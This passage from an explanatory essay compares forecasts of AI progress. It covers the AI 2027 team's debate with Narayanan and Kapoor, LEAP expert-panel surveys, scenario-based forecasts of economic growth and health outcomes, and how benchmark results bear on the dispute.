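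Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. For example, the AI models of 2025 were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect a quick fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest, but those who expect slow progress can reply that AI has only done the tasks that were easiest to describe and check.

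Forecasters can make such explanations testable by giving a date, for instance by saying that better software will fix the mouse problem within a year.

The workshop's participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI did automate AI research. Some thought it self-evident that such AI would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought companies would first have to collect data and adapt the AI to each new field, at considerable cost. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to different views on how much AI can learn from a few examples and how far a field depends on trial and error. If AI needed a lot of data and many rounds of experiments, large effects on medicine or materials science would lag behind the automation of AI research. This is good evidence that people who agreed about autonomy in AI research would still disagree about other sciences, though Toner and colleagues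 do not say how many participants held each view.

The participants did agree on what to measure. The report ranks AI research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership. In January 2026, its writers knew of no benchmarks for strategy or leadership, so AI might almost fully automate AI research before anyone had much data on the hardest tasks. They suggested tracking how much computing power companies devote to experiments designed by AI, which would show how far managers trust its judgement. They also suggested tracking whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, as the expanding pie model predicts.

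### The search for near-term disagreements

At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. According to Asterisk, they were surprised to find none. Carlini then talked to others in the two camps and wrote the first draft of the November 2025 joint article, in which both sides accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology.

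One of the article's predictions that readers can begin to check is that by 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might beat expert humans on all the capability benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The writers thought this was possible even for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on the third version under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The best score in March had been 0.5%.

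| Prediction in the joint article | Period | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks | By 2027 or 2028 | Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was very fast |
| AI speeds up research, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | METR estimated a roughly twofold speedup of AI research at Anthropic |
| AI cannot work autonomously for long periods | Until strong AGI | Agents worked for six days in Kirgis and colleagues' test, but the research was poor |
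| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Doubtful in mathematics, unless independence includes choosing the question |
| AI may still fail to book a flight reliably | End of 2029 | Too early to say |

The predictions about benchmarks and flights describe only what may happen, so neither outcome would refute them, but the prediction about scientific discovery is bolder.

The two sides would also draw different conclusions from the same benchmark results. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are meant to represent, so a perfect score on a programming benchmark would not show that AI could replace programmers. The *AI 2027* team agrees that scores overstate AI's usefulness but thinks they do so by less, and it treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Their long-term forecasts therefore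 moved little closer when they agreed on the scores.

Benchmarks can also fail simply because their tests are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The joint article lists points of agreement but not what would change anyone's mind. One reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's views. The reader also asked the *AI 2027* team whether its forecast would still hold if AI automated 60% to 70% of AI research but people had to supply the creative ideas. The article says more work will follow on ways to tell the two futures apart.

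### What would have changed Narayanan's mind

Cotra and Narayanan had been more specific in their April 2025 conversation. Narayanan named several developments that would count against his claim that the slow pace of gaining real-world experience limits AI progress. The table compares these developments with what had happened by late 2026.

| Development | What Narayanan said about it | By late 2026 |
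|---|---|---|
| AI acquires a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory or simulation, such as driving or planning a wedding | It would be the most convincing kind of experiment | Partly: Anthropic reported that Claude could control robots better on tasks it had not trained for, mainly in simulation |
| A small team builds a reliable shopping or wedding-planning agent, even if it is too slow and costly to sell | "Super convincing" | Not clearly |
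| A general personal assistant works without special setup in 2025 or 2026 | It would be a big shift | Not clearly: none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work |
| AI companies defer to AI on a wide range of decisions, including purchases and the movement of large sums of money | It would substantially change his views | Partly: Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, under human supervision |

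The last development is the most relevant to the pace of research, but the evidence for it is mixed. The rapid rise in Anthropic's figure is the sort of change Cotra described, but the figure covers only research, and Cotra had also imagined AI leading teams and spending the company's money. As of September, people still set OpenAI's research priorities. Narayanan could reasonably say that his condition had not been met, while Cotra could say that there had been substantial progress toward it.

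They also discussed testing whether a model could learn a new language from a phrasebook. Cotra had found the existing study unsatisfying because the model never became fluent, and Narayanan agreed that they would want to see human-level fluency. Such tests are hard to run because researchers must be sure the model has not already seen the language.

Nearly all of these developments would move Narayanan towards Cotra's view. Cotra proposed measuring how well skills transfer from games and code to messier tasks, but she did not say how poor the transfer would have to be, or for how long, for her to accept his speed limit. It is therefore clearer what would count against the slow forecast than against the fast one.

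The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who feared an AI catastrophe and people who doubted it would happen. After weeks of discussion, their forecasts had barely converged. That project was about risk, but it suggests that people can understand each other's reasons and still disagree.

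### What expert panels expect

Surveys include many more people than debates do. The largest regular one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month, the institute questions AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

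In spring 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI here as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

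People often quote the year 2050 without its condition. Multiplying the experts' two median answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation treats the two medians as if one person had given both.

Experts in the same survey were less cautious about AI's importance. Panellists used a scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with "the technology of the century", such as electricity, and another 35% to the two higher levels combined, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also compare it to electricity. Many experts who expect AGI late therefore still take seriously the chance that AI will be more important than that by 2040.

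### Forecasts that AI outran

Some of the panel's near-term forecasts were too low. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. More than 80% of the expected increase had happened in less than three weeks.

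Forecasts in a late 2025 survey missed by even more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert thought the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Other models had already solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 added only two. The institute also cites its earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

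Mathematics may provide another example. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covered science and medicine, 277 experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In 2026, The Economist credited OpenAI with solving one of these problems. A single event cannot refute a 10% forecast, because such events should happen one time in ten. Some forecasters had also given low figures because the prize rules require at least two years of checking after publication, rather than because they doubted AI's ability.

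These misses are a good reason to expect the experts' AGI date to move earlier. They are weaker evidence that the experts underestimate AI's effects on science, because a forecaster can be wrong about programming problems and right about clinical trials. The panel's drug forecasts will test that more directly. In 2025, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040.

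Even those forecasts measure AI's share of drug sales rather than the pace of drug development. If AI discovered every new drug but regulators approved no more drugs than before, the share would reach 100% without any acceleration. The experts also forecast that about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI in 2030, up from 3% in 2022, but that share could also rise without research speeding up.

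### What if AI progress is rapid?

Forecasts that assume a given level of AI capability come closer to the crux test. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for such forecasts. Participants took eight hours on average and considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030.

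In the "slow" scenario, AI assists people with tasks such as literature reviews. In the "moderate" scenario, AI collaborates effectively, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the "rapid" scenario, autonomous AI researchers can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI also has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The rapid scenario therefore combines research autonomy with high task coverage, but it does not specify how quickly people would adopt the technology.

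The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. When economists and AI experts both assumed that scenario, their median growth forecasts moved further apart. The forecasts should have converged if the two groups disagreed mainly about autonomy and coverage.

| Forecast of annual US economic growth | Economists | AI experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | None |
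| 2025–2029, in the rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.4 points |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points |
| 2045–2049, in the rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 1.8 points |

The later period is the better test, because the earlier one ends before AI has to reach the capabilities in the scenario. The two groups disagree more about powerful AI's effect on the economy than their overall forecasts suggest. Neither group's median is close to the 30% annual growth that some economists discuss.

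Karger and colleagues also tested Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress rather than about its economic effects. They divided the spread in the economists' forecasts into four parts. The figures below are for growth in 2045–2049 and compare the rapid scenario with the other two combined.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual economists' uncertainty about growth within each scenario | 75.3% |
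| Disagreement between economists about growth within each scenario | 19.4% |
| Individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. More than 98% of the part that comes from disagreement is about growth within a scenario. This contradicts Cunningham's claim, at least for these economists.

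The result depends heavily on who answered. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their median growth forecast was only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than overall, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Disagreement about AI progress would matter much more among people who thought rapid progress would raise growth from 2.5% to 30%, because the same difference would change their expected growth by 3.7 points. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what divides economists from Amodei, though it is strong evidence about what they disagree on among themselves.

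Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent the people who expect the fastest progress. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey. They also say that participants may have imagined different levels of AI within the same scenario, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They think this effect was small, because participants interpreted the scenarios similarly in their written explanations. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

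The economists gave reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, which they compared to that of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips.

But slow economic growth does not necessarily mean slow science. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected labour productivity to grow by 4% a year in 2050, compared with about 1.9% in 2025. Erdil and Barnett estimate that research now contributes 0.4 percentage points of that growth. On that estimate, if all of the increase came from research, its contribution would rise about sixfold. The economists probably expected much of the increase to come from automating other work, but the survey did not separate the two sources.

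### Health forecasts

LEAP asked about health in June and July 2026, again with different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress was slow, but 500,000 if it was rapid. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be the main cause of the decline in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from patients.

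The forecasts of US life expectancy are easier to compare with Amodei's. Life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79. Over the next 77 years, to 2100, the median expert expected it to rise by 6 years if AI progress was slow and by almost 16 if it was rapid. Even with rapid progress, it would rise only about 1.2 times as fast as it did after 1946. Amodei thinks a single decade with powerful AI could double the human lifespan.

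The expert forecast depends on more than the pace of medical research. Saving a child adds more years to average life expectancy than saving someone of 85, so the same amount of medical progress now adds fewer years than it once did. Many forecasters also expected richer Americans to benefit more. But someone who expected AI to cure most major diseases and slow ageing within a few decades would have forecast much more than 95 years, so the median expert evidently expected less medical progress than that, even with rapid AI progress.

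### Updates from the fast side

The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have moved in both directions. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo and Larsen pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two years and Lifland pushed his back by four, according to Asterisk. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier. It argues that following individuals is useful because a change in who answers can by itself shift a panel's average.

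In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and said it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved. The project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Someone could accept the project's date for such a system and still reject the forecast in *AI 2027* of what would follow.

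A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others also concentrates on the pace of AI. According to Exame, it says some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If this happens, forecasters will have less to disagree about on autonomy, at least in the fields where it happens, but they could still disagree about how long a cancer trial will take.

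### Different meanings of advanced AI

Comparing dates from these exercises is risky because each uses its own threshold. Strong AGI, for example, has to match the best people, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. *AI 2027* therefore predicts a more capable system than LEAP's experts do, and predicts it sooner.

LEAP's definition of AGI could leave out autonomy, the part of research that matters most here. An AI system that did 90% of a mathematician's tasks might count as AGI even if it could not choose a worthwhile question. A system could also run biology projects alone and not count as AGI because it was worse than good lawyers at legal work.

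The rule for judging whether a forecast came true can also cause confusion. LEAP has asked panellists to predict what other experts will later judge to have happened. Being certain that 30% of those experts will choose the rapid scenario is different from giving it a 30% chance of winning most of their votes. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it had presented one such question.

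The debates and the surveys have opposite weaknesses. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor hold the views in dispute, but they are only a few people, and people willing to write an article together may be unusually ready to find common ground. The surveys reached hundreds of people, but few of them seem to expect anything like what Amodei forecasts. A better survey would test whether autonomy is the main disagreement by asking members of both camps how many major discoveries and approved drugs they expect in the ten years after an autonomous AI scientist exists.
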